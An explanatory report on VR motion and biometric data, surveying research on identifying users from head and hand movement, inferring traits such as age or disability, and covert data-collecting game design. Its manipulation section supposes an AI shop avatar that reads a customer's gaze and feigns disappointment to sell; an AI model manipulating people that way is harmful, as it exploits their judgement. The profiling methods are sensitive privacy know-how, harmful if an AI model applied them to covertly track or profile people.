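# Biometric Data and Personalised Avatars in Virtual Reality: Privacy and Manipulation Risks

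## What headsets record and who receives it

Virtual reality (VR) surrounds a person with a computer-generated scene, usually through a headset with a display in front of each eye. Extended reality (XR) includes VR as well as augmented reality, which lays digital objects over a view of the real room, and mixed reality, in which digital and physical objects can interact. People use XR for games, education, job training, military exercises and socialising in shared virtual places, where each person is represented by a digital body called an avatar.

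A headset has to measure its wearer to draw the scene, but the measurements have other uses. The way people move can reveal who they are, as well as things they never chose to disclose, such as their age or health. A platform could also use the measurements to fit an avatar's face, gestures or conversation to one person's weaknesses. Researchers have tested identification many times, in some cases on tens of thousands of people. The evidence on manipulation is much weaker, and a lot of the writing about it is argument about what could happen.

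### Eighteen numbers per frame

An ordinary consumer kit consists of a headset and a controller for each hand. The system records the position and rotation of all three over time, and this record is called motion data. Each device's position takes three numbers (how far along the room it is, how far across and how high), and its rotation takes three more (how far it has turned, tipped and rolled), so one snapshot of the head and hands takes 18 numbers. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rate as 60 to 144 snapshots a second. That is 1,080 to 2,592 numbers a second, or nearly four million an hour at the lower rate.

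A VR headset cannot work without tracking the wearer's movements. When the wearer looks left, the software has to redraw the scene from the new angle, separately for each eye, and fast enough that the world does not seem to move with the head. When the wearer reaches for a virtual cup, the software needs the hand's position to detect whether it has touched the cup. A phone app can often still offer some functions without access to the phone's location, but a VR application cannot draw the next frame correctly without the position of the head. A simple off switch for tracking would therefore make the headset unusable.

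### Eyes, faces and whole bodies

Headsets can track more than the head and hands. In *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on movement and privacy in XR, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) sort the signals into five kinds and count how many of the 62 papers that try to extract private information from movement use each kind. Many of those papers combine several kinds, so the counts add up to more than 62.

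| Signal | How a device captures it | What a recording can hold | Papers using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Motion sensors in the headset | Position, direction, speed, acceleration | 40 |
| Hands | Controllers, or tracking of the bare hands | The same, or the positions of points on the hand | 28 |
| Eyes | Eye-tracking sensors | Gaze direction, pauses and jumps of the gaze, pupil size, blinking | 28 |
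| Whole body | Tracking suits or external cameras | Positions and angles of the joints | 3 |
| Face | Inward-facing cameras or infrared sensors | Points on the face, or the strength of preset expressions | 1 |

The low counts for face and body probably reflect the hardware available to researchers, and they don't show that those signals are harmless. Headsets also record more than the wearer's movement, using microphones, outward-facing cameras and, in Meta's Quest 3, a depth sensor that applications use to map the room.

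Most headsets in use do not track the eyes. TechRadar's *The best VR headsets in 2026* lists the lack of eye tracking among the Quest 3's drawbacks, and the cheaper Quest 3S lacks it too. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, reports that those two and the older Quest 2 made up 57.3% of headsets in the November 2026 survey of users of Steam, Valve's PC games store. Eye tracking is now spreading from the more expensive end of the market. *Best VR Headsets 2026* (2026), VR.org's buyer's guide, describes it on Apple's Vision Pro (from $3,699), Valve's Steam Frame (from $1,059) and Sony's PlayStation VR2 ($399, but now hard to find in the United States). The Steam Frame went on sale in September and made up 8.8% of headsets in the Steam survey by November. Meta's next device, the $1,300 VR Glasses due in spring 2027, will also track the eyes, according to Heaney (2026) in *Meta VR Glasses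 Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300*.

Valve and Meta have a practical reason for adding eye-tracking sensors, which let a headset concentrate its computing power or bandwidth on the part of the picture the user is looking at and show the rest in less detail. As a result, gaze data exists on the device whether or not anyone wanted it for another purpose.

Face tracking is less common. The Vision Pro tracks the wearer's face to animate a likeness for video calls. HTC's Vive Focus Vision tracks eyes and hands and accepts a separate face tracker, according to the retailer Dell. The evidence for Samsung's Galaxy XR is weaker. A compilation of other sites' reviews, also titled *Best VR headsets 2026*, lists it as having both eye and face tracking. VRChat, a social platform where people meet as avatars, added built-in face tracking to a public test version in October 2026, according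 to *VRChat Gets Native Face Tracking Support In Open Beta* (Luna, 2026). Before that, avatars needed add-ons to show anything beyond basic gaze and eyelid movement.

### The path of a wave

When someone in a shared virtual place waves to a stranger, the headset and controller register the movement first. The data are at their highest quality at this point, and the company that makes the device or its operating system can access all of them.

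The application next receives the stream through the platform's programming interface and uses it to draw the wearer's own view. It may get fewer signals than the device collects, but it also has data on what the wearer was reacting to. Recordings from *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game in which players slice flying blocks, list the type, place and timing of every block alongside the player's movements. Applications have sometimes had more access than users would guess. *Securing the Metaverse* (Pierson, 2023) describes a 2022 demonstration on two popular headsets in which researchers eavesdropped on speech using two motion sensors, the accelerometer and gyroscope, that software could read without asking permission.

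In a multi-user world, the application sends the stream to a server, which handles everyone's movements and passes them on to the other users' devices. Each device then draws the avatar. When a stranger sees a cartoon fox waving a paw, their headset has received the coordinates that make the paw move.

Nair and colleagues treat all four recipients (device, application, server and other users) as potential attackers, each weaker than the one before because the system can reduce or compress the data at every step. They add that attacks from a server or another user are among the hardest to detect because they happen far from the victim's equipment.

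Ibragimov and colleagues group attackers by the point at which they obtain movement data. All of them receive it through normal use or sharing of XR, so none has to break into anything.

A device attacker controls the sensors, the platform or the operating system. It gets the best data before any protective software has acted, and may decide whether such software runs. Accountability restrains it, because a headset maker can be identified and found and has a reputation to lose, but this works only if someone outside the company can notice the misuse.

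Real-time attackers use the live data stream. A developer can read it through the programming interface, and another user can film an avatar and use software to estimate the positions of its joints. Victims will seldom learn who captured their data. The data are of lower quality, though, because a developer may receive only some of the signals and a recording may be short, badly angled or partly blocked.

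An after-the-fact attacker works from stored recordings, such as public datasets, application logs or leaderboards. For example, *Beat Saber* players can install an add-on called BeatLeader, which posts their scores to a public ranking with a recording of each performance so that others can check that the score is genuine. Nair and colleagues obtained 2,669,886 of these recordings from 55,541 players, who had knowingly chosen to publish their play. An attacker who downloads such a recording has only the data it preserves, but can study it for as long as they like.

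### Why a new avatar does not hide the wearer

Users can still be identified by their movements after changing their avatar and username, though they may assume they are anonymous. The platform supplies the avatar's appearance, but the wearer's own head and hands supply its motion. Neither a new avatar nor a new username changes how high the wearer holds their head or how they swing an arm. Nair and colleagues plotted the paths of five *Beat Saber* players hitting the same pair of blocks, and the differences between players are visible to the naked eye. Software can use such differences to pick one player out of more than 50,000.

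The practical danger is that someone could link accounts their owner meant to keep separate. Ibragimov and colleagues describe an attacker who has a victim's leaked password, uses movement data to find the victim's other accounts, and tries the password on them.

The avatars described so far are controlled by people. An AI avatar, such as a virtual shop assistant or companion, is a digital character whose speech and behaviour come from software. It may look the same as a person's avatar, but the data travel differently. When two people talk, the server relays each person's movements to the other. When a person talks to an AI avatar, the software's operator can both receive the person's movements and decide how the character responds. Either kind of avatar becomes a personalised avatar when someone adapts its look, voice or behaviour to a particular user.

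### Identifying someone and inferring something about them

The word "biometric" often covers both identification and inference. Identification means finding out which known person produced a recording, as a fingerprint reader does. Inference means estimating something about the person, such as their age, their stress or their interest in a product. Pierson therefore separates biometric data from "biometrically-inferred" data, and argues that existing laws do not cover the full range of either (their legal meaning varies from place to place). Pierson borrows the term "biometric psychography" from the American lawyer Brittan Heller for one kind of inference, which is reading people's likes and motives from their bodily reactions to target advertising or recommendations at them. Heller compares these reactions to a "like" button that people press without meaning to.

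Identification and inference differ in how the data is used, and a single recording can serve both. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that an attacker has to change little to switch between them. To train an identification model, a researcher uses movement recordings labelled with the names of the people who made them. If the researcher replaces the names with another label, such as gender, the same recordings and learning method can produce a model that infers gender. An operator's promise never to identify anyone therefore gives little assurance about what it will infer.

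Of the 62 attack papers, 49 study identification. Only three study behaviour, intentions or preferences, the information most useful to someone who wants to influence a user.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Knowing a person's preferences is different from influencing them, and influence can be acceptable. Persuading someone means openly giving them reasons they can weigh and reject. If an AI avatar in a virtual shop points out that a jacket is waterproof, it is persuading the shopper, even though it works for the seller. Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

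In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person is unaware of and could not easily discover. For example, a virtual shop's software might work out from a customer's gaze and posture that they give in when an assistant looks disappointed, and then make the avatar look disappointed. The customer would see the expression without knowing why it appeared.

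In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. One reason to agree is that people often recognise a guilt trip while it is working on them, and it seems no less manipulative when they do. Klenk argues instead that manipulators are careless about reasons. They want a certain effect, and they do not choose their means in order to show the other person the reasons for or against the decision. Software that tries out expressions and keeps whichever one sells the most jackets fits this description rather well, whether or not the customer knows about it.

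The dispute affects which remedies would work. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling customers how the avatar works should largely prevent it. If Klenk is right, telling them changes little, because the software still selects the avatar's face for its effect on sales. A working definition that covers the central cases on both sides is that manipulation influences people by evading or exploiting their judgement, whereas persuasion addresses that judgement openly.

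### How many people use headsets

Headsets collect data from relatively few people by the standards of consumer technology, and sales are falling. Nair and colleagues put sales at nearly 10 million VR headsets in 2022. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* reports that the research firm Omdia counted 1.9 million XR devices shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 38.7% fewer than a year earlier. About a quarter of those were glasses, which leaves roughly 1.4 million headsets. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments to fall 12 percent in 2026* gives Omdia's forecast for the whole year as 6.2 million devices, which would require shipments of 4.3 million in the second half.

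Other firms define the product categories differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that VR headset shipments fell 18% in the second quarter, with Meta holding 54% of the market. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports 5.1% market growth for the same quarter. That growth came mainly from products IDC labels "extended reality", a term it uses more narrowly than usual. IDC's figures fell by 22.3% for mixed reality and 37.6% for virtual reality.

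Shipment figures are a poor guide to how many people use a headset. Johnson (2026) reports in *Steam Frame Is 5th Most Used PC VR Headset* that 1.75% of Steam's users used a headset with a PC in October 2026. Steam has 130 to 135 million monthly users, so that is about 2.3 million people. The share rose from September, but the longer trend is downward. The figure excludes the many people who use a Quest without a PC, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

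Social VR can nonetheless draw large crowds. In January 2026, about 110,000 people were playing *Gorilla Tag* at once, according to UploadVR (2026). Road to VR's *'VRChat' Breaks All-Time Concurrent User Record with Japanese Anime Concert* reports that VRChat reached a then-record 156,716 simultaneous users during a concert the following month. Some of them will have been using ordinary screens, since VRChat does not require a headset, but the crowd was still nearly three times as large as the group of *Beat Saber* players whom Nair and colleagues tried to tell apart.

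## Identifying a person from head and hand movement

Software can recognise people in VR from their ordinary movements, without a special gesture. *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* (Miller, Herrera and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 511 people, most of them visitors to a technology museum, who watched five 20-second 360-degree videos and answered questions inside the headset after each one. Most participants stood in one place and looked around. The software picked the right person out of the 511 about 95% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess.

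### Turning movement into a list of numbers

Most learning methods need a fixed-length list of numbers, but recordings differ in length, so Miller and colleagues cut each recording into one-second pieces. Their equipment took 90 snapshots a second, so each piece held 90 readings for each of the 18 channels that describe the position and rotation of the head and hands. They reduced the 90 readings on each channel to five statistics: the lowest, the highest, the mean, the median (the middle reading) and the standard deviation (how widely the readings spread around the mean).

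For instance, someone's headset might move between 1.61 and 1.65 metres above the floor during one second, with a mean and median of 1.63 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Those five numbers show how high the head is and how much it moves, but not the order of the readings. Five statistics on each of 18 channels make 90 numbers, which form the feature vector for that second.

The researchers gave the vectors to a random forest, a learning method that builds many decision trees and combines their predictions. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the headset rose above 1.7 metres. They used the forest to predict the person's identity for every second of a video or questionnaire, and took the most frequent prediction as the final answer. They trained it on four videos and four questionnaires per person, less than five minutes in all, and tested it on the remaining video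 and questionnaire. Accuracy was 95.3%, but fell to about 75% when they trained it on only one video and one questionnaire, 69 seconds on average.

Height was the most useful feature for identifying people. When the researchers scrambled the headset-height values so that they no longer matched the right people, accuracy fell to 82%, a larger drop than for any other feature. The way people held the controllers at rest also helped identify them. With head rotation alone and no position data, the software was right only 19.5% of the time.

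Miller and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the experiment. Each person's data came from a single visit, usually of about ten minutes, and nobody took the headset off between videos. The software may therefore have partly recognised the visit rather than the person, from where someone stood or how the headset sat that day. When the researchers removed all data on horizontal position, accuracy was still 92.5%, so where people stood explains little of the result. The fit of the headset and the grip on the controllers could still have contributed, and only a second visit could have tested this.

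### How software told 55,541 players apart

Nair and colleagues avoided this problem with the *Beat Saber* recordings described earlier. They grouped consecutive recordings into one session if they were no more than ten minutes apart, which gave 713,013 sessions. They used each session only for training or only for testing, and a player's training and test sessions almost always fell on different days. The players lived in more than 40 countries and used more than 20 types of device.

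To choose the features, the researchers ran trials on 500 randomly chosen players, starting with the 90 numbers of the 2020 method. They then described rotation with a quaternion, which uses four numbers in place of three angles, raising the total to 105. Next they added 22 numbers describing the block and the cut, including the block's position and colour, the angle and speed of the cut, and how far the player missed the ideal point and moment. These numbers allow software to compare players doing the same thing, because two players' arms may move differently simply because one is cutting a high block on the left and the other a low block on the right.

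The final version also separates the swing towards the block from the follow-through. It has 105 numbers for the second before the cut, 105 for the second after it and the 22 about the block, for a total of 232. In the table below, a sample is the data around one block, and the last column gives accuracy when the software combined a player's samples.

| Features | Numbers per sample | Right from one sample | Right after combining samples |
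|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, rotation as angles | 90 | 69.3% | 93.4% |
| Movement, rotation as quaternions | 105 | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Block and cut only | 22 | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| Block plus one second of movement | 127 | 83.8% | 98.2% |
| Block plus the seconds before and after | 232 | 93.2% | 100% |

The best learning method in these trials was LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The time and memory it requires grow with the square of the number of people. Nair and colleagues calculated that a single classifier for everyone would take more than seven days and nearly four terabytes of memory to train, so they built three layers of smaller classifiers instead.

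In the first layer, ten classifiers each learned to distinguish about 5,500 players. Each test sample goes to all ten, and every classifier outputs one of its own players, even though nine of them had no training data from the right person. The software accepts the answer with the highest probability. This layer alone identified the right player 90.2% of the time.

The second layer also has ten classifiers, but the researchers divided the players into different groups. The correct player tends to score well in both layers, while the incorrect players who score well usually differ between layers. Adding the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, therefore favours the correct player. Accuracy rose to 91.0%.

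For the third layer, the researchers used another set of sessions to find out which players the first two layers confused with each other. They grouped those players and trained an extra classifier on each group. When the first two layers predict a player in one of these groups, that group's classifier makes the final choice. With all three layers, accuracy reached 94.3%.

That figure comes from 100 seconds of play. A single two-second sample identified the right player out of 55,541 in 48% of cases. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten seconds of play and 93% with a minute, so the last 40 seconds added little. In 97% of cases, the right player was among the software's three most likely matches. Training used 150 samples, or five minutes of play, per player.

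### How much information it takes

Software needs more information to identify one person in a larger group. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining candidates, so ten bits can single out one person among 1,024 (2¹⁰). In general, picking one of N equally likely people takes log₂ N bits, or about 15.8 bits for 55,541 people.

Much of the identifying information comes from body size. Nair and colleagues checked which of the 232 numbers their classifiers relied on most. The top two were the headset's highest points before and after the cut, which mainly reflect height and posture, and the next six reflected the length of the outstretched arms. The researchers estimate that these eight numbers provide about 12 bits of information, enough to tell some 4,000 people apart. Among 55,541 players, 12 bits would leave groups of about 14 people with roughly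 the same measurements. The remaining 3.8 bits needed to identify one player within a group must come from how the players move.

Identifying one person among 511 takes only about nine bits of information. As Nair and colleagues argue, height and arm length alone could have provided that much, so the 2020 experiment is weak evidence that people have a recognisable style of movement.

To be right every time, the software would need all 3.8 bits from movement. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, its 94.3% accuracy implies at least 14.5 bits of information about who was playing. If body measurements supplied 12 of those, movement must have supplied at least about 2.5. Of the total improvement that the features brought to the classifiers' predictions, the researchers attributed 73.9% to movement, 22.9% to fixed body measurements and 3.2% to the block. These percentages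 can't be converted into bits because the features overlap. For example, a player with long arms may also swing faster.

Identifying one person among a billion would require 29.9 bits. The 12 bits from body measurements would leave about 244,000 matches. Movement would have to supply the other 17.9 bits, and nobody has shown that it can. The *Beat Saber* result guarantees only 14.5 bits in total, leaving a gap of up to 15 bits, and each missing bit doubles the number of people who still match. Longer recordings would not necessarily close this gap, since accuracy had almost stopped rising by 100 seconds.

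### What the *Beat Saber* result leaves open

All the players were playing *Beat Saber*, in which people repeat a small set of arm movements thousands of times and there is an exact record of what each movement was for. Neither is true of a conversation in a virtual café. Nair and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to other kinds of application.

The players also all belonged to the BeatLeader ranking, which most people with a headset never join. Practice seems to matter a great deal. The software identified the 5,000 or so players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, while those with five or fewer were much harder to identify. Nair and colleagues think experienced players develop a consistent personal style. Part of the difference may also come from the training samples. Every player contributed the same number, but a frequent player's samples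 can come from many different sessions, and later work suggests that this variety helps the software.

Equipment may also have helped the software identify players, since each headset's tracking has its own peculiarities and many players probably used the same headset in training and testing. On the other hand, some people had more than one account, and matching a person to their other account counted as a mistake, which slightly lowered the reported accuracy.

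The most important limitation is that the software always chose from a group that included the right person, because every test recording came from someone it had trained on. This is called a closed candidate set. An attacker who records a stranger on a social platform usually cannot know whether that stranger is on file. Since the classifiers always name somebody, the attacker also needs a way to tell when nobody on file matches.

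One way to identify a person from movement is to accept a match only if two recordings are similar enough. Loosening the similarity threshold lets in more of the wrong people but rejects the right person less often. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 1.38% to 7.78% from work by Robert Miller and others, who recorded people throwing a virtual ball with three models of headset. Such a rate might be tolerable for a login check, which compares a person with a single stored profile. But if an attacker compared one stranger with 55,541 profiles, even the lowest of those rates would produce about 770 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more people who are on file.

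Some evidence suggests that software could detect when someone is missing from its list of known people. In Nair and colleagues' first layer, a classifier was right 93.1% of the time when the test player belonged to its group. Accuracy fell only to 90.2% when the most confident answer was chosen from all ten classifiers, so the nine whose groups lacked the player seldom gave a more confident answer than the one whose group included them. This is still easier than detecting strangers, because the right player was always in one of the ten groups.

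Ordinary classifiers also have to be retrained whenever a person is added. In *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning*, Rack, Kobs and colleagues (2023) trained a model to place recordings in an abstract space, with those of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. An operator can then add a person by storing a few reference recordings. The model was trained on players of the adventure game *Half-Life: Alyx* and tested on other players of the game. It did better than a conventional classifier when there was little reference data for each person. Rack and colleagues suggest using it to expose impostors, for example when two avatars in a social world both claim to be the same person. An attacker could use the same method to build up records on strangers.

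### Why accuracy figures rarely compare

Experiments are also hard to compare when their candidate sets differ in size. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that 50% accuracy is no better than chance with two candidates but extraordinary with 55,000, where a random guess succeeds 0.0018% of the time. They recommend reporting accuracy for several sizes of candidate set.

Wang and McMahan (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, used the same identification method throughout and varied only the group size. They worked with recordings of people assembling virtual construction toys. Accuracy on one of the two assembly tasks was 98% with 24 people, 95% with 48 and 93% with 100. It fell because the software had more people to confuse each participant with, not because the participants' movements had become less distinctive.

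Experiments also differ in how much data they test and in the delay between training and testing, so chance levels alone are not enough to compare their accuracy. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studied these differences with 183 students who took a VR course, meeting in small groups for about 30 minutes a week over eight weeks. With the same people and the same type of model, accuracy ranged from 49% to 100%.

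| Experiment | Candidates | Data in each test | Gap between training and test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 360-degree video | 511 | One video or questionnaire | Minutes, headset kept on | 95.3% |
| Nair and colleagues, *Beat Saber* | 55,541 | 100 seconds | Separate sessions, mostly on different days | 94.3% |
| Wang and McMahan, assembly task | 100 | A tenth of a recording | Same recording | 93% |
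| Miller and colleagues, VR course | 183 | About 5 minutes | Different weeks | 49.2% |
| Miller and colleagues, VR course | 183 | About 5 minutes from each of 8 sessions | Same sessions | 100% |

For fairer comparisons, the 2024 paper recommends multiclass AUC, which is roughly the chance that the software ranks the right person above one other person chosen at random. This measure does not depend on the size of the group. The model that was right 49.2% of the time had a multiclass AUC of 93.4%. The two figures differ because the model usually ranked the right student above any one other student, but to be right it had to rank that student above all 182 others. Miller and colleagues estimate that the model would have been right 68% of the time with 30 candidates.

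### Worse data, other weeks and other applications

Later experiments add evidence for the 2023 finding when people keep playing the same game, even if the recordings are poor. They provide much weaker evidence that someone could be recognised anywhere in VR.

Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested identification from poor recordings in *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*. They took the 500 people with the most *Beat Saber* recordings in a large public collection and damaged the data in four ways: adding random errors, cutting the snapshots to one a second, rounding every value to the nearest metre, and discarding everything except one number describing the rotation of the left hand. Accuracy on short samples fell in several of these tests. When the software combined each player's samples, it identified all 500 people under the most severe version of every treatment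 except random errors. With random errors, it still identified everyone when the errors typically measured two metres, and more than 90% of people when they measured five metres.

Random errors are as likely to push a reading up as down, so they largely cancel out over thousands of readings, while a player's habits remain. But this takes a lot of data. Each of the 500 players supplied 400 recordings for training, or about 20 hours at the typical length of three minutes. The researchers also applied only one kind of damage at a time. The result is therefore little evidence of whether an attacker could identify someone after watching them for five minutes through a bad connection.

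Identification methods have also improved since the original experiment. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, built a neural network that learns how to summarise each second of movement instead of using the five fixed statistics. It identified more than 90% of 500 players across sessions, even after earlier protective software had altered their movements.

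Time has a clearer effect on accuracy. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) collects earlier results and finds lower accuracy after longer delays. In one of the experiments it cites, accuracy was 89% to 95% with no delay and 42% a week later. The 2024 course data allow a more careful estimate, because the students met every week. Miller and colleagues trained their software on one week's session and tested it on another. They estimated a multiclass AUC of 86.3% for sessions one week apart and 74.4% for sessions seven weeks apart, which is still far better than the 50% that guessing would achieve on this measure.

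There is less evidence for longer periods. Robert Miller and others compared ball throws recorded up to 18 months apart and, according to the 2024 paper, found no loss of accuracy over days but lower accuracy after seven months or more. Frizzo and colleagues report that in a 2023 field study by Jonathan Liebers and others, accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time, which suggested refreshing the stored data about every nine months. That study also used *Beat Saber* and had only 15 players.

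Two things make this decline less reassuring. First, Miller and colleagues deliberately used speeds and accelerations measured relative to the body, which removed the students' height. Adults' height hardly changes, so an attacker who kept it would probably lose less accuracy over the months. Second, the researchers found that short recordings from several sessions identify people better than longer recordings from fewer sessions. A platform that people use every week can collect such recordings and keep its profiles up to date. The decline is a bigger obstacle for someone who has only one old recording.

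People can also be identified from how they move in other games. Frizzo and colleagues worked with 71 people who played *Half-Life: Alyx* for about 45 minutes on each of two days. The game involves walking, fighting, reloading weapons and solving puzzles, and each person played different chapters on the two days. The researchers trained eight types of model on the first day's data and tested them on the second's, again without the players' height. The models performed better when they received more of the second day's play, and acceleration was the most useful description of movement. Wang and McMahan list an accuracy of 90% from earlier work with the same number of players. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) reports accuracies above 80% in each of four commercial applications, and about 98% in two of them, using movement combined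 with the headset's network traffic. Network traffic alone gave about 80%, so an eavesdropper might not need the movement data.

All of those experiments trained and tested the software on the same application. Recognising a person in one application from recordings made in another is harder, because the software must separate the person's own way of moving from the movements the task requires. For *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) recorded 49 people in four games with different kinds of action and in a social application with no set task. They tried a conventional classifier and a similarity-learning model, and neither worked well when trained on one application and tested on another. The researchers conclude that the risk of unwanted identification in such settings is currently limited, but they expect it to grow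 quickly as the models improve.

Frizzo and colleagues give a more alarming account of the same project, citing an accuracy of 78.5% across five games. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Schach and colleagues, who used four games and a social application, and whose assessment of their own project deserves more weight. Changing the headset seems to be a smaller obstacle than changing the game. Rack and colleagues report that their model, trained on *Half-Life: Alyx*, also worked on the ball throwers, who used three models of headset. However, everyone in that test performed the same short, predictable action. For now, an attacker who wants to link two accounts through movement has the best chance when the victim uses both for the same game.

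## Inferring age, health and other traits from movement

Software can estimate a person's age, health or income from their movements without identifying them. Researchers have studied this much less than identification. In their review, Ibragimov and colleagues counted only eight papers on attacks that infer demographic traits such as age and gender, and eight on attacks that infer health and bodily signals such as heart rate.

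The main large experiment again used *Beat Saber*. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, surveyed 1,006 players about their backgrounds, habits and health. They then tried to predict the answers from recordings of each player's head and hand movements during the game.

### Fifty questions with two answers

The researchers turned 50 attributes into questions with two possible answers, such as tall or short. For attributes measured on a scale, they compared people towards the two ends and left out those in the middle.

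The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Transformers learn how the parts of a sequence relate to one another, so they can use the order and timing of movements, which the summary statistics used for identification leave out. The model took in 1,024 frames, or snapshots, of play at a time. Each frame held 21 values, seven for each of three devices, with rotation given as a quaternion.

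Each test group contained equal numbers of people with each answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without this balance, software could score well without using people's movements. For example, if 90% of the players were men, software that always answered "man" would be right 90% of the time.

When the researchers combined the predictions for each player, accuracy was 86.7% for height and 78.3% for age, but only 68.8% for income, 63% for having any mental disability and 58% for political orientation. The probability that guessing would do at least as well (the p-value) was below 0.01 for 33 of the 50 attributes and between 0.01 and 0.05 for eight more.

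These percentages are easy to misread because the software only had to choose between two groups, not measure someone's height. Fortune (2023), for example, reported that researchers "figured out" players' height, weight, foot size and country with more than 80% accuracy.

### What 63% accuracy means

Half the people in each test group had the trait, but the share may be far smaller in an ordinary population. Suppose that 10% of people have a mental disability, and that the software is right 63% of the time both for people who have one and for people who don't. Among 1,000 players, 100 have a disability, and the software flags 63 of them. It also wrongly flags 37% of the other 900, or 333 people. Only 63 of the 396 people it flags have a disability, so a positive prediction is right about 16% of the time.

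When a trait is rare, false positives from the many people without it can outnumber the correct predictions. If a share *b* of people have the trait and the software has accuracy *a* both for people with it and for people without it, the chance that a positive prediction is right is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). At the 86.7% accuracy achieved for height, a positive prediction about a trait held by 10% of people would be right only 42% of the time.

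An accuracy of 63% is close to useless for learning about one particular person. The chance that the person has a disability is 10% before the software is used, 16% if it flags them and 6% if it doesn't. An employer who used the software to turn away disabled applicants would reject more than five people without a disability for each person with one, and would still miss 37% of disabled applicants. Watching someone for longer might not help, because the published accuracy already combines predictions for each player.

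Sorting a population requires less accuracy than judging an individual, because an advertiser can profit while being wrong about most people. In the example, disability is 2.6 times as common among flagged people as among the rest. An advertiser who showed an advert to 396 people at random would reach about 40 with a disability, compared with 63 if it were shown to the 396 people the software flagged. With millions of users and cheap adverts, that gain could be worthwhile. If a population were evenly split politically, a campaign using the software would reach 58 people of the intended leaning in every 100, instead of 50.

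This calculation assumes that the software is equally accurate for both groups, and the result changes somewhat if it isn't. The software could also average 63% by correctly classifying 46% of people with a disability and 80% of people without one. About 20% of its positive predictions would then be correct.

### How far to trust the statistics

If movement revealed nothing, one would still expect two or three attributes in 50 tests to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The study found 41, which is too many for chance to explain, although it may explain a few of the weaker results. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and 23 attributes still pass.

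Some of the p-values are probably too low, because the same people appear in the results more than once. For each attribute, the researchers drew between three and seven test groups of 20 people and pooled the results, which gave 60 to 140 test cases. For reaction time, the 140 cases came from 98 players. If the software gets a person wrong once, it will probably do so again, so a repeat adds less evidence than a new person would.

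This matters most for the weak results. Random guessing gets at least 70 out of 120 answers right about 4% of the time, but it gets at least 35 out of 60 right, the same percentage, about 12% of the time. If the 120 cases came from only 60 people, a result that looked significant might not be. Accuracy for height and age is far enough above 50% that this hardly affects those results.

Leaving out the middle of the range also made the task easier. For weight, the researchers used only 98 of the 834 players who reported it. Distinguishing heavy players from light ones is weak evidence of how well the software would work on people of average weight, and a stranger is quite likely to be one of them.

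The players also reported their own traits in the survey. If some of them rounded up their height or ticked the wrong box, the errors probably made the software look slightly less accurate than it was. Self-reporting is a bigger problem for mental health, because some people have a condition without knowing it and others would rather not report one. The 63% therefore measures how well the software predicted what people said about their mental health, which may differ from what a doctor would find.

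When the software identified married players, it may have been detecting their age. Fortune reports that it was more than 70% accurate for marital status, but there is no obvious reason why married people should swing a sabre differently. Older players are more likely to be married, and the software could often tell older players from younger ones. Income and employment raise the same problem. Testing equal numbers of married and unmarried players does not solve it, because the married players will still tend to be older. A better test would compare married and unmarried players of the same age.

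Nair and colleagues reply that the leak matters whatever its cause. They are right about privacy, because a player who wanted to keep their marriage private has lost that privacy even if the software inferred the marriage from their age. But the cause affects how much an operator gains. A platform that already has a user's date of birth would learn little from a prediction that rests on age, and the prediction might fail among people for whom age and marriage are less closely linked. Such links between attributes also mean that movement reveals fewer than 41 separate things, although 41 attributes were significant.

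### An escape room built to collect data

*Beat Saber* is an ordinary game, so the researchers could use only what it happened to reveal. A developer could instead design a game to collect the information they want. Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*. Their 50 participants each spent about 10 to 20 minutes in a virtual escape room set in an office building. In each room, the player solved a puzzle to find a password and said it aloud to move on. The game was designed to reveal more than 25 attributes, and it included five rooms that collected nothing of interest, to disguise the others.

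In one room, monitors displayed letters on the dotted plates used to test colour vision. Most players would read "daisy", while someone with red-green colour blindness would read "as". Both passwords opened the door, so neither would have reason to suspect a test. In another puzzle, players copied the poses of stick figures on a wall. One figure held its arms straight out to the sides, and when the player did the same, the distance between the controllers revealed their wingspan. In a similar puzzle, players did squats, and the researchers took a shallow squat as a sign of low fitness.

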